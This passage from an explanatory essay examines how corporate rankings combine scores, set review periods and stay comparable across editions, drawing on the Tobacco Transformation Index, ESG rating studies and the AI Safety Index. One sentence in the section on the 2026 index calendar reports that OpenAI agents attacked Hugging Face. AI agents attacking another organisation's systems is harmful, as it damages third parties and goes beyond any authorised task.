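total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

A weighted arithmetic mean is common and easy to explain. It also allows *compensation*, meaning that a company can offset a low score on one indicator with a high score on another. The weights determine how much of one score makes up for another. In the tobacco index, a company that goes from 0 to 5 for disclosing its legal breaches gains 0.225, more than three times what it would lose by going from 5 to 0 on the volume of high-risk products sold. For this reason, the handbook argues that weights in an arithmetic mean are trade-offs, although designers usually choose them as measures of importance.

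The *geometric mean* makes compensation harder, because it multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × s₆^w₆

A publisher can also keep the arithmetic mean and add a rule about weak domains, such as requiring a minimum score in every domain or capping the total at a set number of points above the lowest domain score.

Suppose an index gives equal weight to three domains: strategy, marketing and sales. Halden scores 4.5 out of 5 in both strategy and marketing because its policies are excellent, but 0.6 in sales because almost everything it sells is cigarettes. Merrow scores 3.0 in all three.

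| Rule | Halden | Merrow | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.2 | 3.0 | Halden |
| Geometric mean | 2.3 | 3.0 | Merrow |
| Minimum of 1.0 in every domain | Fails | 3.0 | Merrow |
| Total capped at 2 points above the lowest domain | 2.6 | 3.0 | Merrow |
| Number of domains won | 2 | 1 | Halden |

Under the geometric mean, even full marks for strategy and marketing would bring Halden only to 2.5, still below Merrow. This method also gives Halden more reason to improve sales than strategy, because an extra 0.3 adds about 0.33 to its total if earned in sales but only 0.05 if earned in strategy. Under the arithmetic mean, the same gain adds 0.1 in any domain. The OECD handbook notes that low scorers tend to prefer arithmetic means, though a geometric mean gives them a stronger incentive to work on their worst areas.

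The last row is a simple version of what the handbook calls a non-compensatory approach, which uses the order of the companies in each domain and ignores the distances between them. Despite its name, the approach favours Halden here, even with the company's cigarette sales, because losing a domain badly counts the same as losing it narrowly. The approach suits a publisher that has several equally important goals and no defensible way to trade one for another. It suits a safety ranking less well, because a very poor result in one domain may be what readers need to know about.

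If the minimum score is 1.0, a company with 0.9 fails, so one researcher's reading of one policy can decide whether it passes. The geometric mean can be even harsher, because a zero in any domain makes the total zero, even if the company scored zero only because it published nothing. A cap is probably the best compromise for a safety ranking. It stops a company from making up for a serious failure with good paperwork, readers can check it without a calculator, and a small error in the lowest score changes the total only slightly. The publisher still has to choose the size of the cap, which is another value judgement.

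The AI Safety Index has no such limit. The Future of Life Institute averages six domain scores equally, so a developer can partly make up for lacking a credible plan to control very advanced AI by publishing the instructions it gives its models. Anthropic's overall C+ in 2026 includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain on extreme risks from future systems.

### Would other weights change the order?

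Because the weights and the method of combining scores are matters of judgement, a careful publisher tests whether the ranking depends on them. The handbook recommends recalculating the index many times, leaving out some indicators, allowing for errors in the data, and changing the normalisation, weights and aggregation method. *Uncertainty analysis* shows how far each rank moves, and *sensitivity analysis* shows which choice moved it. The publisher can then print a range beside each rank, such as "fifth to seventh".

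Only a rough version of this test is possible for the AI Safety Index's 2026 results, because the institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but domain scores as letters. The letters appear to be rounded down, so an F, which converts to 0, could stand for any score up to just under 0.7.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta keep the first four places in that order whichever domain is left out, even after allowing for rounding. They also keep that order if each domain is weighted in proportion to its number of indicators.

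The next three places are much less secure. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by 0.01, closing the gap. xAI is further back at 0.65, but its position depends heavily on Current Harms, the domain that covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use. xAI got an F there, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-.

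| Developer | Published score | Average of the six letters | Average without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Using the letter grades, xAI moves from seventh to fifth when Current Harms is left out. But the grades are rounded so much that they put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai even with every domain included, which contradicts the published scores. Working backwards from the published totals is more careful. Without Current Harms, Z.ai would average between 0.66 and 0.72, Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70, and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78. xAI would certainly pass both if its actual Current Harms score was below about 0.3, but might not if it was higher.

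There is a case for giving the domain less weight, since one of the institute's own reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". There is also a good case against reducing its weight. Reviewers failed xAI partly because people had used its model Grok to produce sexual images of children, and a safety ranking that ignored this would be hard to defend. The test doesn't settle which weight is right, but it does show that readers should treat fifth, sixth and seventh place as roughly level, and that the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud isn't meaningful.

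Changing the aggregation method would have a larger effect. Six of the nine companies have at least one F. If each F counted as zero, a geometric mean would give all six an overall score of zero, so Meta and Mistral would tie. To use this method, the institute would have to use the unrounded scores or set a small positive minimum.

### Why do ratings of the same company disagree?

The best evidence suggests that weights cause little of the disagreement between publishers of rankings, although arguments about rankings often concentrate on them. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six specialist agencies' 2014 ratings of the environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct of the same 924 companies. Investors buy these ratings from the agencies.

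The ESG agencies disagreed widely. Correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell exactly together. Agreement was lowest on governance, at 0.30, and highest on the environment, at 0.53. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. The comparison is a little unfair, because credit agencies all estimate the chance that a borrower won't repay, whereas ESG agencies first have to decide what good conduct is.

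To find out why the agencies' ratings disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate how the agency combined its categories into a rating. The formulas reproduced the original ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, which was enough to divide the disagreement into three parts.

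| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both include lobbying, but one counts it for more | 6% |

Even if two agencies agreed on every weight, most of their disagreement would therefore remain. This breakdown of the disagreement depends partly on how the researchers grouped the indicators, since two indicators in the same category may not measure the same thing. But the researchers got similar results when they used categories from an accounting standards body, and again when they used 2017 data that left out one of the agencies.

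Changing the weights can still reorder companies that are close together, as xAI and the two Chinese developers are. The 6% describes disagreement between agencies that had already chosen their weights, not how far a company's rank would move if one agency chose very different ones. But the study gives publishers a good reason to work more on measuring conduct than on refining their weights. SaferAI and the institute's panel, for example, put Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks in a different order despite using largely the same indicators.

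The researchers also found a *rater effect*, or halo effect, in which a company that an agency scored highly in one category tended to get high scores from that agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which company and which category the agency was judging. It arises possibly because an analyst who has formed a good opinion of a company reads the rest of its documents more generously.

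An expert panel could easily have the same problem. Anthropic led five of the six domains in the 2026 AI Safety Index, which may reflect consistently better conduct, reviewers' general opinion of the company, or both. The institute already assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, and not all of them grade every domain. It could have each reviewer grade only one domain, for all nine companies. But with seven reviewers and six domains, most grades would then rest on one person's judgement, so the institute would need a much larger panel.

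## What period should a ranking cover, and how often should it appear?

A score describes what a company did over a particular stretch of time, which may have ended long before anyone reads the table. The publisher makes four choices about timing:

- The *review period* is the span of time whose conduct counts.
- The *evidence cut-off* is the date after which researchers ignore new information.
- The *publication date* is when readers get the results.
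- The *interval* is the time between one edition and the next.

The period a ranking covers and its cut-off date for evidence are easy to confuse. Suppose a ranking scores conduct in 2025 and has a cut-off of 1 June 2026. If a journalist reveals in March 2026 that Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, broke an advertising law in 2025, the breach counts. If Halden breaks the same law in February 2026, the breach counts only in the next edition, even if the researchers already know about it.

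The other choices determine how old the evidence is when someone reads it. If a publisher takes *L* months from cut-off to publication and publishes every *I* months, the evidence in the latest edition is always between *L* and *L + I* months old. The Future of Life Institute closed the evidence for the previous edition of its AI Safety Index on 8 November 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the results were published 24 days later, on 2 December. But that edition remained the latest until July 2026, when its evidence was nearly eight months old.

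### Levels, totals and changes

The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* has no single review period. It treats time differently in different parts of the score, and multiplying its weights gives the share of the score that depends on each approach.

| What researchers measure | Examples | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 2019 | Sales, prices, number of countries with reduced-risk products | 22.5% |
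| Change from 2017 to 2019 | The same items | 22.5% |
| Total for 2017 to 2019 | Spending on acquisitions, research, equipment and marketing | 27.25% |
| Documents, with no stated period | Policies and disclosures | 27.75% |

Every indicator that measures a company's current level of performance is paired with one of equal weight that measures change, because the designers wanted to recognise "continuous improvement". If the index scored levels alone, a company that has sold reduced-risk products for decades would keep a high score without further effort, and a company that had just begun to reform would score as low as one that never intended to.

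The change indicators compare 2017 with 2019 and ignore 2018, so an unusual year at either end can distort them. If Halden cuts the price of its e-liquids for the last three months of 2019, its sales ratio for that year rises, which improves both its level and its change. If a later edition compares 2019 with 2021, the same promotion counts against Halden because the 2019 figure is inflated. A trend line through all the years would be less sensitive to one unusual year, though with only three years it wouldn't help much.

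### Is tripling a small number an improvement?

The tobacco index measures absolute change, subtracting the 2017 figure from the 2019 figure. Suppose Halden's ratio of reduced-risk to high-risk sales rises from 0.01 to 0.03, while the ratio of its invented rival, Merrow Tobacco, rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

| Measure of change | Halden | Merrow | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in the ratio | 0.02 | 0.05 | Merrow |
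| Percentage growth in the ratio | 200% | 12.5% | Halden |
| Rise in reduced-risk products' share of all sales | 1.9 points | 2.5 points | Merrow |

Halden's ratio has tripled, but Halden scores lower than Merrow under the index's method. If Merrow's change is the largest in the field and the smallest is zero, Halden gets 2 points out of 5.

This is mostly right, though it seems harsh. If both companies sell 100 billion cigarettes a year throughout, Halden has added the equivalent of 2 billion cigarettes in reduced-risk products and Merrow has added 5 billion. Percentage growth would favour companies that had barely started. A company could go from 0.0001 to 0.001, a tenfold increase, by opening a few shops. A company starting from zero would have no growth rate.

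The drawback is that a company with a high level can more easily produce a large difference, so the two halves of the score partly reward the same thing. The share of all sales is a reasonable compromise. Merrow still leads on that measure, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.5.

Absolute differences work less well for cigarette sales. If China National Tobacco had cut its 2019 sales by 1%, it would have sold about 23 billion fewer cigarettes. The Thai state monopoly sold about 18 billion that year, so even closing down would have produced a smaller fall. The indicator for changes in high-risk volume is worth only 1.4% of the score, so it can't distort the total much. But a publisher that wants to judge managers should still use percentages, and keep the absolute figure for readers who want to know about harm.

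### Long periods and short ones

A longer review period makes scores more stable but slower to reflect reform. Suppose Halden spends $20 million a year on cigarette research and $5 million on reduced-risk research for two years, then swaps the two amounts in the third. Merrow spends equally on both every year, so its ratio of reduced-risk to cigarette research spending is always 1.0. Halden's ratio for the latest year is 20/5, or 4.0, which ranks it well above Merrow. Its ratio over all three years is 30/45, or about 0.7, which ranks it below Merrow.

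If Halden keeps up its new spending, the three-year ratio rises to 1.5 a year later and reaches 4.0 only the year after that. This delay would be unfair to managers who had changed direction. But if the third year was a one-off, perhaps because Halden paid for a single large clinical trial, the three-year figure would describe the company more accurately.

The right period depends on the conduct being measured. Acquisitions are rare and large, so a single year of them is weak evidence of a company's strategy, and three years is sensible. A company can change a written policy in a day, and readers mainly want to know which version is in force.

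Policies are the easiest conduct for companies to time to a ranking's cut-off date. A company that knows the date can publish a new policy the day before and earn the same points as a rival that has followed a similar one for years. The Future of Life Institute emailed its 2026 survey 44 days before it stopped collecting evidence, so every company that received it had advance notice. A publisher could reduce the advantage of last-minute announcements by giving half the points for a new policy and the rest once it has been in force for six months.

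Regular editions help too, because researchers can check whether a company did what it said it would. In December 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with promising to publish its whistleblowing policy soon, and noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. In the next edition, the institute found that Anthropic had published its policy, but it found no comparable progress at Z.ai, which reviewers criticised for relying on government guidance. A promise with no delivery date should probably earn credit in only one edition.

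### How long should a breach or a broken promise count?

The simplest rule is a fixed window. If breaches count for three years, Halden loses a point for each one until the third anniversary and then gets it back overnight, without having done anything. A publisher can avoid that jump by reducing the penalty gradually. If the penalty starts at *P* and halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it is

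penalty = P × (1/2)^(t/h)

If Halden's penalty starts at 1 point and has a half-life of two years, it falls to 0.71 points after one year, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after four. The penalty shrinks because older breaches are usually weaker evidence about present managers. A second breach of the same kind should restore the first penalty to its full value, because it suggests that nothing has changed.

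The publisher also has to decide which date to count an incident from. If it uses the date of the breach, a company that hides a breach for three years escapes the penalty, so it is better to use the date the public found out. Lawsuits are harder to date because the harm, the complaint and the verdict can fall in different editions. In 2026 the institute's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, as well as allegations in suits against OpenAI and Google. One answer is to record the allegation when it appears, with a partial penalty, and apply the rest if a court upholds it.

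Withdrawn promises are harder to score. Suppose Halden promises to stop advertising cigarettes and later abandons the promise, while Merrow never makes one. Neither now has a commitment, so an indicator of current policy gives both zero. If the publisher deducts more from Halden, companies learn that it is safer to promise nothing. If it doesn't, Halden can earn points for years from its promise and then drop it without scoring lower than Merrow.

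The publisher should probably score the missing commitment once, then treat the withdrawal as evidence about Halden's other promises. A company that has dropped one major pledge should get less credit for its next one until it has kept that one for a while, because the main problem is that readers can no longer rely on what Halden says. The publisher should also check why the company withdrew, since replacing a weak promise with a stronger one is not a step backward.

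### The calendar of the 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes enough dates to reconstruct the timetable of its last two editions.

| Step | Winter 2025 edition | Summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard used to choose companies | 8 October | 11 April |
| Survey sent | 13 October | 20 April |
| Evidence closed | 8 November | 3 June |
| Evidence given to reviewers | 10 November | 3 June |
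| Results published | 2 December | Early July |

The whole process took about eight weeks in 2025 and about twelve in 2026, which is fast for an index of this size. Even so, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new models by the time the winter edition appeared, and the institute warned readers that the edition did not cover them.

The summer edition had similar gaps. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the institute chose the companies, so the model did not affect the decision to keep DeepSeek for one more edition. The institute had made the same exception for Meta the previous winter. Without that exception, no grade would have shown Meta's later improvement.

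OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Axios had reported the new grades two days earlier. Later that month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the attack came too late to count in the summer edition.

No cut-off could have prevented such gaps, because something important may always happen the following week, but a publisher can make clear which events the grades cover. The introduction to the institute's July report discusses several events from after 3 June, including a US government order to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 and an interview with the company's chief executive on 10 June. A reader could easily assume that the grades took these events into account. The events may have influenced the grades indirectly, since the reviewers received the evidence on 3 June and could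 read the news while they graded. A checklist scorer can ignore a late event more easily than an expert who is forming a general opinion of a company.

### Did the company change, or did the index?

A company's score may change because its conduct changed or because the publisher measured it differently. The Future of Life Institute tries to limit the second possibility by keeping its indicators "largely stable". For the winter edition it kept 32 of 34 indicators, dropped two and added three. For the summer edition it kept all 35 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Two of the eight reviewers also left and one joined, and Mistral entered the ranking. Meta answered the survey after skipping it the previous time, while xAI skipped it after answering the previous time.

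Meta and xAI were also the two companies whose moves in the ranking made headlines, so the survey is an obvious possible explanation. A company that doesn't reply loses credit on the indicator for replying and leaves researchers with less evidence about its internal practices. But the survey can't explain every change in score, because DeepSeek answered neither time and its score fell slightly more than xAI's.

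The new indicators are a less likely explanation for xAI's fall. Both belong to the domain on current harms, where xAI already had an F. Its grades fell in four of the other five domains, whose indicators had not changed.

It also helps to check whether many companies' grades moved together. In risk assessment, the grades of six of the eight companies fell and only Meta's rose, although the list of indicators was the same. The six developers may have done worse, since the institute was assessing newer models and some came with little documentation. But a stricter panel would have produced the same pattern, and the published grades don't show which explanation is right.

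Adding a company to an index can change the average score even if no company's conduct changes. The mean score fell from 1.56 for the eight companies in the winter edition to 1.27 for the nine in the summer edition. The summer mean for the eight companies in both editions was 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for about two fifths of the fall.

Readers also need to know how large a change is worth noticing. The institute prints an arrow beside a company whose letter grade changed. OpenAI got a downward arrow because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it across a grade boundary. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither got an arrow. The institute would inform readers better if it printed the change in score and marked it only when it was larger than the usual disagreement between reviewers.

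Editions of an index are hard to compare once the indicators change. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* said in 2023 that later versions would adjust its indicators as the technology and policy developed. The second edition kept the same 100 indicators. The third revised them, adding some on training data, usage and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

The average score rose from 37 to 58 in the second edition, then fell to about 41 in the third. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. Exame notes that the researchers mention the new criteria when they make this comparison, and advises caution in reading the fall. Caution is justified because the editions are not directly comparable. The average rose when developers began to submit their own reports, and fell when the questions and companies changed. Individual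 results can be more convincing than the average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while the average rose by only four points, so a general change in difficulty is unlikely to explain its higher score.

### Keeping editions comparable

A publisher can keep a core set of indicators unchanged and report a separate score for them in every edition. For example, if an index has ten equally weighted indicators and the publisher replaces two of them between editions, it can still report a score for the other eight in both.

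| Halden's average score | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Eight indicators in both editions | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Two indicators later dropped | 5.0 | – |
| Two indicators newly added | – | 1.0 |
| Published total | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Halden's total falls by 0.6 even though it improved on everything that the publisher measured twice. The core score shows this at once.

A core must contain only indicators that researchers can measure again. The institute dropped two indicators in 2025 because it could not repeat the one-off tests behind them, run by a British government body and the technology company Cisco, on newer models. A core also becomes less useful with age, as companies learn to satisfy it or the law begins to require what it measures. The publisher should therefore use the core to track changes and base the ranks on the full index.

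Another remedy is to rescore the old edition by the new method. If Halden's earlier conduct would have earned 0.5 on the two new indicators, its earlier total becomes 2.9, and its score rises to 3.2 instead of falling as published. This gives the fairest comparison, but it requires evidence from the earlier period. Sales records from 2017 are still available in 2019, so the tobacco index can calculate the starting and ending figures for a change by the same method in a single edition. A survey asking a company about its internal practices two years ago can't be expected to produce reliable answers.

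A publisher that uses an expert panel can test whether its graders have become stricter. The institute keeps its old evidence sheets, so it could give each reviewer two or three from the previous edition along with the new ones. If the panel graded the old evidence half a grade lower than the previous panel did, readers would know to discount a drop of half a grade in a company's result.

Dated updates between editions can deal with major events. SaferAI, for example, revises its ratings of safety frameworks from time to time rather than on a fixed schedule. The risk is that updates without a schedule may not get done. When the institute compiled its summer evidence, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety research, had not been updated since September 2025, so the institute had to add the later research itself. Rescoring one company after a scandal is also unfair unless researchers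 check whether its rivals have done the same thing. An update should therefore add a dated note beside the company's score and leave its rank unchanged until researchers have reassessed every company.

With such notes, a publisher doesn't have to produce a full edition so often. Tobacco companies report sales yearly and change their product ranges slowly, so little is lost by publishing every two years. AI developers replace their main models within months, which is a reason for the institute's half-yearly schedule. But Anthropic's score moved by only 0.01 between the last two editions, a change too small for a full regrading to measure. With yearly grading and an evidence update halfway through, readers would probably learn as much and reviewers would have more time.

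## What happened when tobacco companies were ranked?

The Tobacco Transformation Index ranked the same 15 companies in September 2020 and September 2022, using 35 indicators and research in 36 countries. Swedish Match, which doesn't sell cigarettes, came first both times. Philip Morris International, whose money paid for the index, came second.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in September 2017 with $80 million from Philip Morris International, the first of twelve planned yearly payments of that size. *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's Tobacco Transformation Index*, a critique on Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath website that monitors the tobacco industry, cites the foundation's 2019 tax return for the index's main costs. The foundation had paid or promised about $6.5 million to Euromonitor, which did the research and scoring, and $4.9 million to SustainAbility, a consultancy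 that ran the consultation meetings.

The foundation first called the project the Smoke-Free Index. In July 2019 a Southeast Asian tobacco control alliance complained that it had been publishing its own index under that name since 2016. People at the foundation's meetings also disliked the name, because Philip Morris International used the phrase "smoke-free future" in its publicity. The foundation then chose the present name.

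It is unclear whether a third edition appeared. In *Differential Progress*, a commentary in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, Gay (2022) expected one in 2024. In May of that year, the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. In November 2025, Tobacco Reporter's page of articles about the index listed only three, none apparently about a later edition. This is weak evidence that the index stopped, because the magazine may not have covered a new edition.

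### Two editions, almost the same order

The table gives each company's rank in both editions. The last two columns show how many cigarettes it sold in 2019, according to the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology*, and its rank by that number, with the fewest first.

| Company | 2020 rank | 2022 rank | Cigarettes sold in 2019 (billions) | Rank by fewest cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
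| Swedish Match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1= |
| Philip Morris International | 2 | 2 | 706 | 14 |
| British American Tobacco | 3 | 4 | 669 | 13 |
| Altria | 4 | 3 | 105 | 10 |
| Imperial Brands | 5 | 5 | 219 | 11 |
| Japan Tobacco | 6 | 6 | 476 | 12 |
| KT&G | 7 | 7 | 81 | 8 |
| Swisher | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1= |
| ITC | 9 | 9 | 67 | 6 |
| China National Tobacco | 10 | 10 | 2,311 | 15 |
| Tobacco Authority of Thailand | 11 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
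| Vietnam National Tobacco | 12 | 11 | 47 | 5 |
| Eastern Company | 13 | 13 | 79 | 7 |
| Gudang Garam | 14 | 14 | 87 | 9 |
| Djarum | 15 | 15 | 38 | 4 |

Only two pairs of companies ranked next to each other swapped places between editions. TobaccoIntelligence reported that scores rose for ten companies in 2022 and fell for five. Most of the score is relative, so a company could gain points because the leader did worse rather than because it improved.

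According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Tobacco Transformation Index Finds Most of the 15 Largest Tobacco Companies are Failing to Advance Harm Reduction*, reduced-risk products made up 44% of 2019 net sales at Swedish Match, 19% at Philip Morris International, and 5% each at British American Tobacco and KT&G. Thirteen of the 15 ranked companies got at least 95% of their net sales from high-risk products.

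High-risk products made up about 97% of the 15 companies' sales by volume in 2019. Tobacco Reporter's *Transformation Index Finds 'Differentiated' THR Progress* (2022) puts the figure for 2021 at about 95%. This small improvement is uncertain. TobaccoIntelligence reported that, before the second edition, the index team proposed reconsidering whether American chewing tobacco and dip, a moist snuff, are high-risk. If the team moved them to the reduced-risk group, the high-risk share would have fallen without any change in what people bought.

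The index also found that the companies' sales of smoked tobacco fell by only 1.2% a year between 2017 and 2019. At that rate, sales would take about 57 years to halve.

The foundation publicised these results, which were unfavourable to the industry. The ranking was more favourable to the foundation's funder, Philip Morris International, which sold 18 times as many cigarettes as Djarum, the company ranked last. Gay suspects that Djarum would do better in an index of how many people each company's products harm. But the number of cigarettes sold mostly measures a company's size, and ranking by it would put Thailand's state monopoly third because it is small.

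Philip Morris International's second place is not in itself evidence of bias. If the aim is to reward companies for replacing cigarettes with reduced-risk products, a company at 19% should rank above companies at 5%. Any bias is more likely to be in that aim or in the choice of which products count as reduced-risk.

Swedish Match's first place is a poor example of transformation, because the company had divested its cigarette business in 1999 (Planet of the Vapes, 2020), two decades before anyone ranked it. In 2019 it still got more than half of its net sales from products that the index calls high-risk, including cigars and chewing tobacco. By 2021 it was the only one of the 15 ranked companies to sell more reduced-risk products than combustible ones by volume. The index team attributed this mostly to nicotine pouches in the United States and snus (tobacco that users place on the gum) in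 Sweden.

### When second place buys first place

Both editions ranked Philip Morris International and Swedish Match separately, because Philip Morris International bought Swedish Match in November 2022, weeks after the second edition came out. A third edition would have had to treat them as one company.

The purchase would have changed the scores a lot. The table applies the index's min-max formula to the 2019 ratios of reduced-risk to high-risk sales by value, but omits the index's adjustments for health risk and national income. The combined company's score is based on the assumption that Swedish Match would supply 5% of its sales.

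| Company | Ratio before | Score before | Ratio after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Match | 0.79 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Philip Morris International | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| British American Tobacco | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| A company with no reduced-risk products | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Philip Morris International's ratio barely changes, but its score more than triples because the company that had set the maximum is gone. British American Tobacco's score also triples, although it took no part in the deal. Both scores rise without any smoker switching products. The buyer could also earn points for the purchase itself under an indicator, worth 2.5% of the total, that rewards spending more on acquiring reduced-risk businesses than high-risk ones.

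Gay wrote that cynics would notice that Philip Morris International, which ranked second and whose money funded the index, might be about to buy the top-ranked company. The purchase would have raised Philip Morris International's reduced-risk share from 19% to about 20%, and under an absolute standard its score would have risen by a similarly small amount.

### The funder and the companies' suggestions

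A publisher that takes money from a company it ranks has a conflict of interest, however honest its staff are. The bylaws of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and its agreement with Philip Morris International were meant to guarantee the foundation's independence. The foundation reported that many participants in the 2019 consultation thought these measures were not enough. Nearly all of them still considered the index worth trying, but people who thought the funding was an insurmountable problem had stayed away from the consultation.

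Several participants wanted the foundation to turn the index into an independent organisation with other donors. The foundation later promised to "evaluate alternative governance structures", including funding. Before that promise, it had expected to receive money from other sources for its own finances, but in June 2020 it said on its website only that it "may seek" some.

The funding also limited who helped design the index. SustainAbility cancelled a meeting in Thailand for lack of interest, amid reports that academics would boycott it. The Turkish government cancelled another meeting. According to Tobacco Tactics, nobody on the advisory panel in September 2020 had experience in tobacco control, although the panel's charter called for it. The boycott was understandable, but it kept away the people most likely to object to the design.

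The foundation's original request for proposals ruled out consulting tobacco industry employees about how to make the index. But the team later invited all 15 tobacco companies to comment, and defended this as best practice among other indexes. Four commented on the design, and three of them, Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco and Swedish Match, also discussed it by phone.

Those three took the top three places in 2020. According to Tobacco Tactics, they supplied extra data during the calls, whereas the Tobacco Transformation Index team said the calls covered the timetable, the indicators and companies' questions. If taking a call were unrelated to rank, the chance of this result would be 1 in 455. But a company that has invested in reduced-risk products has more reason to take the call, and would probably have scored well without it.

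The changes the team made after hearing from companies are better evidence of influence. Companies argued that the index should compare investment in reduced-risk products with investment in high-risk ones. The team then added ratios for research and capital spending, which together make up 16% of the final score, and a ratio for marketing spending, worth another 1.35%. All three favour companies with large budgets for new products.

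But people at the 2019 meetings, which excluded tobacco companies, had also called the capital spending ratio centrally important. The companies clearly influenced the index, but the team refused other requests from them, such as removing the indicators on prices and on sales by value. It also moved moist snuff from the reduced-risk group to the high-risk group between May and September 2020, after companies had argued that it was less dangerous than cigarettes.

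### The risk scale

To compare products, the index needed a scale of how dangerous each one is. For this scale, the foundation's *Preliminary Index Methodology* relied mainly on two papers. One, by Nutt and colleagues (2014), recorded the opinions of a panel of experts, and its authors admitted that they lacked hard evidence for most products on most criteria. An editorial in the medical journal The Lancet called the paper's evidence "extraordinarily flimsy".

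When companies questioned the classification, the team replied that it had commissioned a review of the scientific literature. The foundation paid Biochromex, a research company, $29,100 for the review, which drew on 320 studies of toxic emissions and disease. The reviewers posted their paper online without peer review on 16 September 2020, five days before the index's report. Tobacco Tactics found that the paper neither listed the 320 studies nor identified their funders, so readers could not tell how much of the evidence came from tobacco companies.

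The index uses the resulting scale in ten indicators, which make up 39% of the score. The most disputed rating is for heated tobacco, sticks that a device warms without burning, because they dominate Philip Morris International's range of new products. Heated tobacco did worse than chewing tobacco in the studies of emissions, but the final scale puts chewing tobacco in the high-risk group and heated tobacco in the reduced-risk group. The reviewers had studies of disease among users of chewing tobacco, which showed that it was much less dangerous than cigarettes. They had no such studies for heated tobacco because it was too new.

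Suppose Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, sells only cigarettes and heated tobacco. If the scale put heated tobacco in the high-risk group, Halden would have no reduced-risk sales and would score zero on the sales ratios and their rates of change, which make up 31.5% of the index.

Heated tobacco may well be safer than cigarettes. In July 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration let Philip Morris International say that its heated product, IQOS, reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but found too little evidence for a claim of reduced risk. Because the science is this uncertain, the team should have published how the ranks would change if heated tobacco were rated worse.

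The team argued in its defence, correctly, that no internationally agreed scale existed. Anyone ranking these companies on harm reduction would have to make a similar judgement. A publisher with no tobacco money would have drawn less suspicion, but it would still have needed to list the studies and wait for peer review.

### The unexplained income multiplier

The draft index had separate indicators for whether companies behaved consistently in richer and poorer countries. A company that sold nothing in poorer countries would have scored zero on these indicators, so the team replaced them with a multiplier. The methodology refers readers to its scoring section for details, but that section covers only the risk scale and the conversion of other products into cigarettes.

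The multiplier affects 11 indicators, which make up 41.6% of the score. Nobody outside the team can calculate those indicators or check whether the multiplier changed the companies' ranking.

The methodology also groups countries in a confusing way. It defines a poorer country as one with a national income of $12,375 or less per person, but lists Brazil, China and South Africa, which were all below that figure, as richer countries. If the calculation followed the list, the multiplier would treat nearly all of China National Tobacco's sales as sales in a richer country.

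When companies objected to the income groups in the draft index, the team cited the World Bank's definitions. That reply did not address the multiplier, which the team had not yet introduced. This is the least defensible fault in the index, because the team could have fixed it by publishing one formula.

### Opposing tobacco control

The foundation said that the index would show what companies did to phase out dangerous products and "any actions they take to impede that progress". The index never scored those impeding actions, because its lobbying indicators, which make up 5% of the score, cover only what companies disclose and promise.

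The index focuses on disclosure because, according to its methodology, the public distrusts the industry and needs to see whom it lobbies. That is a good reason to score disclosure, but it doesn't explain why the index leaves out what companies lobby for. Evidence of this lobbying exists, since another group already publishes a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which ranks countries by how far the industry influences their policies. The foundation's own advisory panel recommended better analysis of companies' "actual behavior".

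Tobacco Tactics sometimes overstates its case. It claims that no indicator addresses how companies behave towards young people, but two indicators, with a combined weight of 4.1%, cover policies to keep products away from young people and the disclosure of breaches. The complaint is partly right, because those indicators measure paperwork more than behaviour. Tobacco Tactics also says that nine of 16 ranked companies were private or state-owned, but there were 15 companies, and nine were publicly traded.

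### Problems that independent funding would not solve

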